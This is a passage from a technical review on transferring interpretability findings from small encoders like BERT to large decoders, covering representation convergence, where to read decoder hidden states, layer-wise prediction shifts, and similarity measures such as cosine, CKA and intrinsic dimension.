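Whether the evidence supports universality depends a good deal on the level of description. Small networks trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) once looked like a counterexample because they seemed to learn different circuits for the same task. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reports that these architectures all use the same class of geometric structure, and concludes that they no longer count against universality. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) makes a similar point about models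 trained from different random seeds, in models up to the size of Pythia 70M. Two such models may learn the same features but store them in different directions, so the features match only after a rotation. If "plural" is (1, 0) in one model and (0, 1) in the other, copying the vector across will fail, but a 90-degree rotation would align the two.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data, with different objectives and even in different modalities, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They give three reasons. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger models are more likely to find the best available representation. Deep networks are also biased toward simple solutions, and the researchers expect this bias to grow with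 model size.

Huh and colleagues' main measure of similarity between two models is how many of an input's nearest neighbours are the same in both models' hidden states. When language models were given captions and vision models were given the matching pictures, better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models. The score reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that indicates strong or weak alignment.

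If the hypothesis is true, it supports inferences from one large, capable model to another, but gives much less support to inferences from small models to large ones. All three reasons predict that models agree more as they grow, so small models could still differ. Among 78 vision models, Huh and colleagues found that the strong ones resembled one another while the weak ones varied. They also think it plausible that a model with a million parameters represents a dog quite differently from one with a billion. GPT-2 small would be among the models whose representations may differ from those of large models.

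*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) also challenges the evidence for convergence, showing that similarity scores can rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. Wider hidden states raise the chance level of many measures. Deeper models raise the reported score too, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs, and two 126-layer models give 15,876. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which inputs belong together and recomputing the score. After the correction, the trend in measures of overall geometry largely disappeared, while agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained.

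*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that the remaining agreement is coarse. Huh and colleagues had used 1,024 pairs of images and captions, and in a set that small the nearest neighbour of a car may just be another vehicle. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set to 15 million pairs, the share of ten nearest neighbours that a vision model and a language model had in common fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Newer language models, ranked by reasoning benchmarks, also did not continue the upward trend.

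This is the strongest criticism of convergence between text and images, but it does little to weaken the narrower claim that language models converge with one another, which is what matters for transfer between them. In the same study, six language models from different families agreed closely on how similar captions were to one another, even among captions for images of the same category, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

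The dispute about overall geometry is also unsettled. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of the trend in Gröger and colleagues' analysis at least partly to correcting a maximum over layers. When they compared models at a fixed depth instead, the trend with language-model size kept its direction. They also attribute part of the collapse on larger sets to ten neighbours covering a shorter distance when there are more inputs.

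A high similarity score would still not show what the representations represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that a state which varies with one property usually varies with others, so correlation alone can't settle which of them it represents. For instance, two models might both separate true statements from false ones, while one tracks truth and the other tracks how often people repeat a statement. Similar hidden states also don't imply similar circuits, as Wilam's two code models suggest.

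### What a good transfer test would hold fixed

A test of whether a finding holds in larger models should change model size and as little else as possible. Model families such as Pythia and Llama 3.1 make this feasible because their members largely share data, tokenizer and training recipe. Researchers can study the effect of the attention mask and training objective with matched pairs of models like those Weller and colleagues built, and the effect of post-training by comparing a base model with the assistant made from it. Fu and colleagues' experiments on numbers are a good template because they varied the data, architecture, optimizer and tokenizer separately.

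The prompts and the measure of success should stay the same as well, because circuits vary so much between versions of one task. Both models also have to be able to do the task. The same threshold can mean different things in models of different width and depth, so it is better to fix the procedure for setting it, for example by comparing each score with the same model's scores on shuffled data. A claim about causal role requires the same intervention in both models, with the direction of the effect predicted in advance.

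Finally, a difference between A and B must exceed the variation between seeds of A. Trott could measure that variation with nine seeds per size, but for the largest models, researchers have to estimate it from smaller ones and assume that the estimate transfers.

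## What a decoder's hidden states contain, and where to read them

A transfer test should change as little as possible from the original experiment. But researchers who move an experiment from BERT to a decoder often have to read the hidden state at a different position, because a decoder computes the hidden state at each word without access to the words that follow.

### One vector for two meanings

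Compare "The bank was steep" with "The bank was closed", counting each word as one token. Write h_i(ℓ) for the hidden state at position i after layer ℓ. In a decoder,

h_i(ℓ) depends only on h_1(ℓ−1), …, h_i(ℓ−1).

In "The bank was steep" and "The bank was closed", the input vectors for "The" and "bank" are the same. A decoder's state at "bank" depends only on these two tokens, so it is the same in both sentences at every layer. The states at "was" are also identical, and the two runs first differ at "steep" and "closed". In an encoder, h_i(ℓ) depends on the states at all four positions, so the vectors at "bank" can differ from layer 1 onwards.

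If two sentences use "bank" in different senses but differ only in their final word, a word-sense probe that reads a decoder's hidden state at "bank" must give the same answer for both. Its accuracy on such pairs is therefore exactly 50%, whether the model is GPT-2 small or Llama 3.1 405B. The model may well represent the correct sense, but only the hidden state at the final word can contain that information.

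Word-sense tests written for encoders often put the cue after the ambiguous word, and decoder studies can include such items too. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, tracked ambiguous words in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 32B. Some of their pairs put the cue first, such as "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money". Others include "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", where the vectors at "pen" have to be identical. In a third kind of pair, the opening words differ but don't determine the meaning, so a distance between the two vectors may reflect the wording rather than the sense. The study's control compares a word across reordered sentences ("The cat chased the mouse", "The mouse chased the cat"). A better control would compare the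 same sense of a word in two unrelated sentences.

Parsing probes have the same limit. In "The old man the boats", "man" is a verb, but a decoder's hidden state at "man" is the same as in "The old man slept", so a part-of-speech probe will probably label it a noun there. Probes that estimate how two words relate in the parse tree cannot use any words after the later one. Average scores may fall only slightly, because the parse suggested by the earlier words of an English sentence is usually right, but errors should be concentrated in sentences where later words show that parse to be wrong.

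Coreference is easier because a pronoun usually comes after the name it refers to, so the pronoun's hidden state can record the link, though the name's hidden state can't. Some pronouns also depend on later words. In "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big", replacing "big" with "small" changes what "it" refers to but not the hidden state at "it".

The loss is greatest at the start of the input, where a token has the fewest earlier tokens to attend to. *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026) measured this in multimodal models, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Two-way attention raised a probe's accuracy on the first patch from 62% to 76%, and on the third from 71% to 79%.

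For many word-level properties, though, size and training can outweigh the effect of the causal mask. In *LLM2Vec*, BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes for part of speech, named entities and chunking (dividing a sentence into phrases). Three decoders of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, all with the causal mask, beat a strong encoder, DeBERTa-v3-large. The decoders were much larger and had trained on more text, so the result doesn't show that the mask is harmless.

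### Choosing a reading position

BERT adds a special token, [CLS], to the front of every input. Researchers often use its final hidden state to represent the whole text, because [CLS] can attend to every word. In a decoder, the first token can attend only to itself, so a special token there would have the same hidden state for every text. Researchers therefore need a substitute. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025), which compares language models with brain scans, uses [CLS] for encoders and the mean over tokens for decoders. A difference between the two groups could therefore come from where the hidden states were read. Using the mean for both would have avoided this.

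The last token is the nearest equivalent of [CLS], because it can attend to the whole text. But its hidden state also has to predict what comes next, and *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) argues that it is the most affected by having to compress a long input into one vector. In *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) showed how fragile it can be. They used the hidden states of Mistral 7B to judge which of two sentences was closer in meaning to a third. Last-token vectors did well on the original sentences but badly when the researchers added one random token to the end of each.

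*Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* (2025) found the last token clearly the best choice for Gemma 2 models with a causal mask, whereas BehnamGhader and colleagues got better results from averaging across tokens. Fine-tuning probably explains the difference. The Gemma models had extra training on each task, which can teach a model to gather the information the task needs at the last position. Interpretability researchers usually want to study a model as it is, so the result without fine-tuning is more relevant to them.

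A word's last token often covers only part of the word. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) gives the example of "corkscrew", which Llama 3.1 splits into "c", "orks" and "crew". At the input layer, the hidden state at "crew" is only the vector for that token, but above it the hidden state can also include information from the other two pieces and the preceding text.

Averaging the hidden states makes the result less dependent on the final token, but it includes early tokens, whose states cannot reflect the words that follow. Springer and colleagues compare "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" with "She loves summer for the warm evenings". If each word is one token, three of the seven vectors in each average are identical, which makes the sentences look more alike than they are. A common remedy weights each token by its position. The first three tokens then contribute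 (1 + 2 + 3)/28, or 21% of the total, compared with 43% in a plain average. Both averages discard most information about which token contributed what.

Researchers can keep that information by placing the vectors end to end. Seven tokens from Llama 3.1 8B then give 28,672 numbers, which makes it much easier for a probe to memorise its training data. Texts of different lengths also need padding or cutting. And if a probe receives the vectors for both "bank" and "steep", it can combine the two words itself, so its success doesn't show that the model had combined them.

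Another option is to give the model the text twice and read only the second copy, which Springer and colleagues call echo embeddings. The prompt asks the model to rewrite a sentence, then gives the same sentence again as the rewrite. At the second "bank", the model can attend to "steep" in the first copy. To test this, the researchers built sentences with identical openings and averaged only over the openings in the second copy. The vectors were typically closer when the endings had similar meanings, which would be impossible on a first reading.

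Repetition doubles the length of the text and creates an unusual situation in which the model can predict each next word of the second copy by copying from the first. Hidden states from the second copy are good evidence of what a model can represent about "bank" once it has the whole sentence, but weaker evidence of how it processes ordinary text.

Another method prompts the model for a one-word summary of the text and uses the hidden state from which the model predicts that word. Next-token prediction then requires information about the whole text, so this state should capture the gist more than details such as word order. Results can vary with the prompt's wording, so Springer and colleagues tested many versions of each prompt.

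*Causal2Vec* (2025) keeps the causal mask but puts a summary token, computed by a small encoder, before the text. This raised average scores by 0.38 points in a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama and 0.60 in Mistral 7B. The method is less suitable for interpretability because some of the information in the decoder's hidden states comes from the encoder.

### Why late layers turn towards the next token

At position i, a decoder starts with the vector for token i and must end with scores for token i+1. If token i is "bank", its hidden state has to change somewhere between the first layer and the last from a description of "bank" into a prediction of the next word. BERT is instead trained to fill in missing words, predicting each one from the hidden state at its own position. Some of the words it has to predict are left in place, so training also encourages the last layer to preserve the input word.

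*Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (2026) maps hidden states from each layer to words in the vocabulary to find where they shift from representing the current token to predicting the next one. In one example, layers 0 to 6 mostly map to the current token and layers 21 to 26 to the next one. The paper repeats the analysis on Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B and concludes that the shift happens late in the network. The mapping is simplest in models that use the same matrix for input and output, which the paper notes is uncommon in models above 70 billion parameters.

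The prediction begins to form earlier than this mapping suggests. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted a separate map for each layer, and even at layer 1 the top choice among roughly 100,000 tokens was the right final token about 20% of the time. Some of this success may come from common word pairs, since a fitted map can learn that "San" often comes before "Francisco". Still, the result suggests that a middle layer may contain information about the next word in directions that the output matrix can't yet use.

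As the hidden state comes to encode the prediction in later layers, it loses information about earlier text. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) reports that when probes were used to identify the previous token in a 12-layer transformer, their loss rose from 2.16 at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12. The typical probability they gave to the right token (the geometric mean) therefore fell from about 12% to 2%. The paper also tested models with separate streams for recording the text and predicting the next word. The recording stream retained information about the previous token through its twelfth and last layer, where the probe loss was 2.03. This is good evidence that the prediction task, rather than depth alone, causes the information to be lost.

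Scott and colleagues found a related pattern for ambiguous words. In Qwen 2.5 32B, the median cosine distance (a measure of the angle between two vectors) between two uses of a word was 0.38 in early layers, 0.63 in middle layers and 0.42 in late layers. Meanwhile, the predictions for the next word grew further apart. The researchers had kept only pairs that led to different predictions, which explains some of that divergence but not why the vectors moved closer together in late layers.

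They also copied the hidden state at the ambiguous word from one sentence into the other. After a swap in Qwen's late layers, about 95% of the top ten predictions matched the source sentence. A high figure is almost guaranteed there, because a state copied in just before the output almost fully determines the prediction at its position. The middle-layer result is more informative, with 66% to 69% matching, compared with about 23% in early layers.

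The final layer is therefore a poor default for studying what a decoder represents about a word. Two uses of "bank" may have similar vectors there because a full stop is likely to follow both, even if their vectors differed clearly in the middle layers.

### Decoders converted into encoders

Researchers can also remove the causal mask. BehnamGhader and colleagues did this in three steps:

1. They let every token attend to every other token.
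2. They trained the model to fill in blanks, but predicted the missing word at position i from the hidden state at i−1, as in next-token prediction.
3. They applied contrastive training, which makes two slightly different encodings of one sentence more alike and encodings of different sentences less alike.

The second step used 1,000 batches of 32 Wikipedia sequences and took 100 minutes on one graphics card for a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives average scores over the 56 datasets of MTEB, a benchmark for vectors that represent whole texts.

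| Model | Causal mask, weighted mean | Causal mask, text repeated | After steps 1 and 2 | After all three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheared LLaMA 1.3B | 35.05 | 39.10 | 41.43 | 49.42 |
| Llama 2 7B | 44.54 | 45.36 | 45.70 | 55.36 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.46 | 50.26 | 49.43 | 56.80 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.98 | 45.32 | 48.84 | 56.23 |

Mistral gained 7.8 points from repetition and Llama 2 only 0.8, so a reading method that works well in one decoder may do little for another of the same size. Contrastive training accounts for much of the final score, but it also raised the score of BERT, an encoder, from 38.33 to 45.45. It made the converted models worse on the word-level probes, while step 2 had improved chunking by 4% to 5%.

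Without step 2, removing the mask usually lowers performance. Llama 3 8B's score fell to 30.56, although Mistral's rose to 46.86. BehnamGhader and colleagues gave each model the same paragraph with and without the mask and compared the hidden states. The states differed sharply at almost every layer and position in Sheared LLaMA and Llama 2, but stayed very similar in Mistral. The researchers speculate that Mistral's original training included some two-way attention.

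Wikipedia was probably in the models' original training data, and 32,000 more sequences are unlikely to have taught them much about English, so most of the converted models' linguistic knowledge must have been in the decoders already. But a probe that succeeds at "bank" after conversion is evidence about the converted model. It shows that the original could learn to represent the distinction there with little training. Under the causal mask, the original still can't do so when the cue comes after the word.

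Developers have since extended the approach. *NeoMME* (2026) lists LFM2.5-Encoder, which also converts the causal convolutions in its source model, and BidirLM, which covers several model sizes and kinds of data.

### Comparisons of matched models

Converted decoders still differ from BERT in size and training data. Weller and colleagues removed both differences by building Ettin, a set of matched pairs of encoders and decoders at six sizes of up to 1 billion parameters.

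Encoders did better at classification. On MNLI, the 400-million-parameter encoder scored 91.3, higher than the 1-billion-parameter decoder, and the 150-million-parameter encoder scored 89.2, compared with 88.2 for the 400-million-parameter decoder. Weller and colleagues then trained the decoders further with masked words and two-way attention. Their MNLI scores stayed roughly the same, but retrieval improved, and the converted 400-million-parameter decoder reached 41.4, compared with the encoder's 42.2.

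The order reversed on generative tasks, where a 400-million-parameter decoder beat a 1-billion-parameter encoder on the average of ten tasks. Encoders with further next-token training matched the decoders at 68 million parameters but trailed by more than six points at 1 billion. Encoders still did better on some individual tasks, since several of the "generative" tasks are multiple-choice tests. On ARC, a set of science questions, the 400-million-parameter encoder scored 35.6 and the decoder of the same size scored 33.6.

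These results are strong evidence that the original objective matters at this scale, but weaker evidence that conversion can't close the gap. The extra training was short, and for the 1-billion-parameter models the researchers cut it to a third because they lacked the computing time.

*Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* partly separates the effect of the training objective from that of the attention mask. The study trained 38 models, with 210 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same text using masked language modeling, next-token prediction, or one after the other. It then fine-tuned all of them with two-way attention. Masked training generally did better on sentence classification and question answering. On token-level tasks such as finding names, next-token training did equally well, and clearly better at 610 million parameters. So next-token prediction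 doesn't seem to harm what a model learns about individual words. But because the study removed the causal mask before every test, its results don't show what a decoder represents at those words with the mask in place.

Both studies measure task performance more than internal structure. Fine-tuning changes the hidden states before the classification tests, and two models with different representations can have the same score.

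In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) compared the hidden states of closely matched encoders trained on medical text. One version predicted masked words throughout. The other spent most of its training on next-token prediction with a causal mask before returning to masked words. Although both ended with two-way attention, their hidden states in layers 0 to 7 of 22 differed 5 to 44 times as much as those of two masked-only models trained with different random seeds. In deeper layers, the difference was about the same as that between seeds.

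The early layers also mattered for performance. The model trained with the next-token detour averaged 61.6 on eight French medical tasks, compared with 58.9 for the masked-only model. Freezing layers 0 to 7 during the next-token phase lowered the score to 59.3, while freezing layers 8 to 14 lowered it only to 61.2. Copying the trained early layers into the masked-only model did not transfer the benefit, probably because the later layers had adapted to different inputs. The largest model had 350 million parameters, so it is uncertain whether the objective affects the same layers in a large decoder.

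Ettin would allow a more direct test of the mask, since Weller and colleagues released 236 checkpoints for each model. Researchers could train the same word-sense probe on a paired encoder and decoder, using some sentences with the cue before the ambiguous word and some with it after. The decoder has to fail when the cue comes after the word, but any gap that remains when the cue comes before it would have to come from how the two models learned to use the same information.

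## Measuring similarity between hidden states

Researchers can compare hidden states directly, without the labelled examples that a probe needs, by measuring how close two vectors are or how a set of vectors is arranged. But a few extreme values can dominate these measures, and hidden states in large decoders contain some very extreme ones.

### Cosine similarity and anisotropy

The usual measure of closeness between two vectors a and b is cosine similarity:

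cos(a, b) = (a·b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths. If hidden states pointed in all directions equally often, the hidden states of two randomly chosen words would have an average cosine of about 0. In most language models the average is well above 0, a property known as anisotropy. A cosine of 0.9 between two words is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the typical value for unrelated words at the same layer.

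In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured anisotropy in ELMo and in the 12-layer versions of BERT and GPT-2. In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between random words was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then climbed to almost 1 in the last layer. BERT and ELMo also became more anisotropic towards the top, although BERT's second-to-last layer was more anisotropic than its last.

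Ethayarajh corrected for this by subtracting the average cosine of random words at each layer. If uses of "dog" in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95 and random words average 0.30, the corrected score is 0.65, and the model represents "dog" in much the same way across sentences. If random words average 0.99 instead, the corrected score is −0.04, so two uses of "dog" are less alike than two random words. With the correction, words from the same sentence were more alike than random words in BERT, but not in GPT-2.

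Researchers disagree about what causes anisotropy. One explanation is that training keeps pushing the vectors of rare words in a common direction, and the other vectors drift as a result. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, tested this on models that read characters or bytes and so have no rare words in their vocabulary. These models were also anisotropic, and those that also predicted characters or bytes seemed more anisotropic. Speech models had average cosines of at least 0.2 in every layer. Even an untrained transformer layer made its inputs slightly more alike. When the researchers added the same vector to every input of such a layer, its attention became more concentrated on a few tokens. They suggest that training favours concentrated attention and that anisotropy is a side effect.

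Machina and Mercer (2024) argued the opposite in *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers*. They found that the larger Pythia models have nearly isotropic embedding spaces, and they linked this to what the final layer normalisation learns. This refutes the claim that every transformer must be anisotropic. Godey and colleagues had already found two exceptions among vision models, and their experiments support the weaker claim that the transformer design tends to produce anisotropy. Work on the cause continues in both encoders and decoders, but the ten models in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) have at most 1.7 billion parameters. GPT-2's cosine similarities of nearly 1 are therefore a poor guide to any particular large decoder, and researchers need to measure the baseline for each model and layer.

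### Massive activations and attention sinks

A single large coordinate can make unrelated vectors look alike. Suppose two vectors both have 100 in the same coordinate, and their other coordinates form orthogonal unit vectors. Their dot product is 100² + 0 = 10,000, and each has a squared length of 100² + 1 = 10,001. Their cosine similarity is therefore 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999, whereas it would be 0 without the shared coordinate.

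The hidden states of language models can contain a few entries far larger than the rest. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call an entry a massive activation if its size exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In a middle layer of Llama 2 7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 entries for a short sentence were massive. The largest was 2,622, while the median was 0.2. Massive activations always appeared in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In GPT-2 and Llama 2 13B, they occur only at the first token. In Llama 2 70B, they can exceed 15,000 and also occur at punctuation and at words such as "and".

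These entries carry almost no information about the text, but the model depends on them. When Mingjie Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero in Llama 2 7B, the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 5.47 to infinity. When they set the same entries to their average values, perplexity stayed at 5.47. Researchers can therefore safely delete these entries from saved vectors before computing a cosine, but deleting them while the model runs would break it.

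Massive activations usually occur at attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) reports that in Llama 2 7B, early layers attend to nearby tokens and deeper layers attend mostly to the first ones. Since softmax makes a head's weights add up to one, the head must attend somewhere even when its output isn't useful. The value vector at the first token is close to zero, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream, as Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*.

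*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how the two phenomena are connected. One or two early blocks write the extreme values into the residual stream, which carries them through most of the network until late blocks cancel them. In Llama 2 7B, block 4 writes them and block 62 cancels them, out of 64 blocks if attention and feed-forward blocks are counted separately. Between these points, normalisation divides each hidden state by its length before the next block processes it. If the same few coordinates dominate a token's state, the block receives nearly the same vector whatever the text, and heads can learn to attend to it.

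The cause of the jump is less settled. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to a single input coordinate and reports that another recent explanation fits only a few models. Shangwen Sun and colleagues also found that changing a model's design could suppress either massive activations or sinks without making the model worse at predicting text. This is consistent with the collapse in Llama 2, because a model can learn to depend on these values during training even though one with a different design may never do so.

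Encoders have a version of the same problem. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) reports that the mean cosine between the first tokens of different inputs is above 0.99 in layers 2 to 11 of both GPT-2 and RoBERTa. For tokens elsewhere, the mean is 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa. The example with the shared coordinate of 100 therefore describes first tokens well in both types of model. The high cosines between other tokens must have a different source, since most tokens have no massive activations.

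Averaging hidden states over tokens can spread the problem from the first token to the representation of the whole sentence. In Llama 2 7B, an entry of 2,622 in one token's hidden state adds about 131 to the same coordinate of a 20-token average. If the other 4,095 entries of the average were about 0.2 in size, two otherwise unrelated sentences that shared this large entry would have a cosine similarity of about 0.99. None of the usual corrections removes the problem completely.

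| Correction | Removes | Leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average cosine of random words | The high baseline of a layer | Any distortion in which words are closest |
| Subtract the mean vector | An offset that all tokens share | Extreme values at only a few tokens |
| Leave out the first token | Most massive activations | Those at punctuation and other words |
| Divide each coordinate by its spread | The dominance of highly variable coordinates | Noise, which it can amplify in coordinates that barely vary |
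| Clip extreme values | Outliers wherever they occur | A smaller offset, if all tokens share the outlier |

### Comparing whole sets of hidden states

Cosine similarity can't compare a BERT vector of 768 numbers with a Llama vector of 4,096. To compare two models or layers, researchers pass the same inputs through both and check whether the inputs are arranged in a similar way. A standard measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019. Put the hidden states from one model in a matrix X and those from the other in a matrix Y, with one row per input, and subtract the mean of each column. The linear version is

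CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if the two arrangements differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale. It is 0 if no coordinate in one model correlates with any coordinate in the other.

Subtracting the means removes a coordinate that is 100 for every input, but not an extreme value that only some inputs have. Suppose two models process 100 tokens, and in both the first token's vector has length 1,000 and the others have length 10. CKA would be above 0.999 even if the models represented the other 99 tokens in unrelated ways.

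Researchers can avoid much of this by comparing only which inputs are neighbours. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, did so to follow sentence structure and meaning through the layers of DeepSeek-V3. Their two sets of hidden states, A and B, came from the same model reading two matched lists of N sentences. For each sentence i, they ranked all the others by distance, so that r^A(i, j) = 1 if j is the nearest neighbour of i in A. They then looked up where that neighbour ranks in B:

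Δ(A→B) = (2/N²) × the sum of r^B(i, j) over all pairs with r^A(i, j) = 1

similarity = 1 − [Δ(A→B) + Δ(B→A)] / 2

If there are 2,000 sentences and the nearest neighbour in either set has an average rank of 200 in the other, each Δ is 2 × 200/2,000 = 0.2 and the similarity is 0.8. If the two sets were unrelated, the average rank would be about 1,000 and the similarity about 0.

Acevedo and colleagues preferred ranks because earlier studies had found that CKA gave very weak signals in high-dimensional settings. Ranks also remain useful when vectors share a large coordinate. For example, if two unit vectors at right angles each gain an extra coordinate of 100, their cosine rises from 0 to 0.99990. If two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.5 gain the same coordinate, their cosine rises to 0.99995, so the second pair still ranks as closer. Ranks are less reliable if the extreme coordinate varies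 between inputs, so the researchers also clipped values at the 5th and 95th percentiles and scaled every vector to length 1. Randomly paired sentences had a similarity of about 0 at every layer, which rules out the inflated chance levels that Gröger and colleagues found in other comparisons.

The case against CKA is weaker than this choice might suggest. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) tested three alternatives to the rank measure on five decoders. Only CKA gave interpretable results, and these broadly agreed with the results from ranks. Another of the three, neighbourhood overlap, is closely related to the measure that Huh and colleagues used to argue that models converge. A measure that works well for comparing captions with pictures can evidently fail for comparing layers of a decoder.

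### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of independent features needed to describe the set locally with little loss. A sheet of paper rolled into a tube occupies three dimensions, but two numbers can locate any point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is 2. Similarly, hidden states with 4,096 coordinates may have a far lower intrinsic dimension.

Researchers can estimate the intrinsic dimension, d, of a set of hidden states from the distances between neighbours. The number of points within a distance r grows roughly as r^d, so reaching twice as many neighbours means going 2^(1/d) times as far. That factor is 2 on a line, about 1.41 on a flat surface and about 1.07 in ten dimensions. Cheng and colleagues measured how much farther away the 2k-th neighbour was than the k-th and found the d that best fitted the ratios. Because noise affects the estimate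 at short distances and curvature affects it at long ones, they looked for a range of k over which the estimate stayed stable.

They applied this to five decoders of 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, each with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. For each 20-token sequence, they used only the last token's hidden state. The intrinsic dimension stayed on the order of 10 but peaked clearly in the middle of the network. In four of the models, the peak began at about layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23.

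The peak seems to reflect language processing, not just the architecture. It was much weaker when the researchers shuffled the words, and untrained models did not have it. Probes for syntax and meaning began to work reasonably well around the same layers, and states from those layers in one model predicted those in another. A smaller and a larger Pythia model also had the peak. But the study included no encoders, so it doesn't show whether the peak depends on the causal mask.

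### Why middle layers look different in encoders and decoders

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) directly compared decoders (Pythia models and Llama 3 8B), encoders (mainly BERT) and Mamba, a recurrent model without attention. They tested the hidden states of every layer on 32 MTEB tasks, including classification, clustering and judging how similar two sentences are. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last. The average gain ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle.

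Choosing the best layer after seeing the scores somewhat favours intermediate layers, because there are many of them and only one last layer. This bias is unlikely to explain gains of 16%, though, and the pattern appeared in all three kinds of model.

Skean and colleagues also computed seven measures for each layer:

- Prompt entropy is high if the tokens of one text spread over many directions.
- Dataset entropy is the same quantity for the average vectors of many texts.
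- Effective rank estimates how many directions the vectors use.
- Curvature is the average angle by which the path from token to token turns.
- InfoNCE, LiDAR and DiME assess in different ways whether a text keeps a similar representation after small changes such as typing errors.

To compute prompt entropy, take the matrix whose rows are the hidden states of one text's tokens. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the shares of its total squared length that lie along its main directions, adding up to one. Then

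entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Prompt entropy stayed high at every layer of BERT but dropped sharply in the middle layers of Pythia. Across Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the drop was deeper in larger models. Skean and colleagues call this drop a compression valley and attribute it to next-token prediction, which they think leads a model to discard details in its middle layers.

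The same region of a decoder looks compressed when measured by entropy but unusually rich when measured by intrinsic dimension, which peaks there. Massive activations explain most of the difference. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that if the first token has squared length M and the other tokens have a combined squared length of R, the strongest direction accounts for at least M/(M + R) of the total squared length. If the first token has length 1,000 and 99 others each have length 10, that minimum share is 1,000,000/1,009,900, or 99%. If all the tokens are also at right angles, the entropy is only 0.14 bits. Without the first token it is 6.6 bits, the maximum for 99 tokens.

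They then tested the explanation in Llama 3 8B by removing the first layer's MLP output at the first token. This prevented the massive activation from forming. The attention sinks disappeared, and entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. Massive activations, sinks and low entropy appeared together in models from 410 million to 120 billion parameters. The valley is therefore real, but it mostly reflects one token. Cheng and colleagues used only the last token of each sequence, so the first token could not dominate their estimates in the same way.

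It's also unclear whether the contrast between BERT and Pythia comes from the training objective. BERT also differs in normalising the residual stream itself, so one token's vector can't grow 100 times longer than the rest, as it can in Pythia. The best evidence for the objective is that, of five image models Skean and colleagues tested, only the one trained to predict the next image patch had a valley. Their results for Llama 3 8B converted to two-way attention were mixed, since prompt entropy rose in one version and fell in another that had further supervised training.

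Anisotropy, near-identical first tokens and the advantage of intermediate layers all appear in both encoders and decoders, though not in every model. Whether middle layers are compressed depends on which tokens the measure includes. The measures also differ in how well they identify useful layers. Task performance across layers was most closely related to DiME, curvature and InfoNCE in Pythia 410M, but to LiDAR and dataset entropy in BERT. These rankings are rough because Pythia 410M has only 24 layers and BERT only 12, but they give little reason to expect that a measure chosen on BERT will identify the best layer of a large decoder.

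## The order of linguistic information across layers

The best-known claim about BERT's layers is that the lower ones process a sentence's grammar and the higher ones its meaning. Older language software followed the same order, using a pipeline of programs. The first labelled each word's part of speech, the next used those labels to parse the sentence, and later ones identified who did what to whom and which expressions referred to the same thing. If large decoders follow the same order, researchers looking for a property in a new model would know roughly which layers to examine first.

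### The pipeline in BERT

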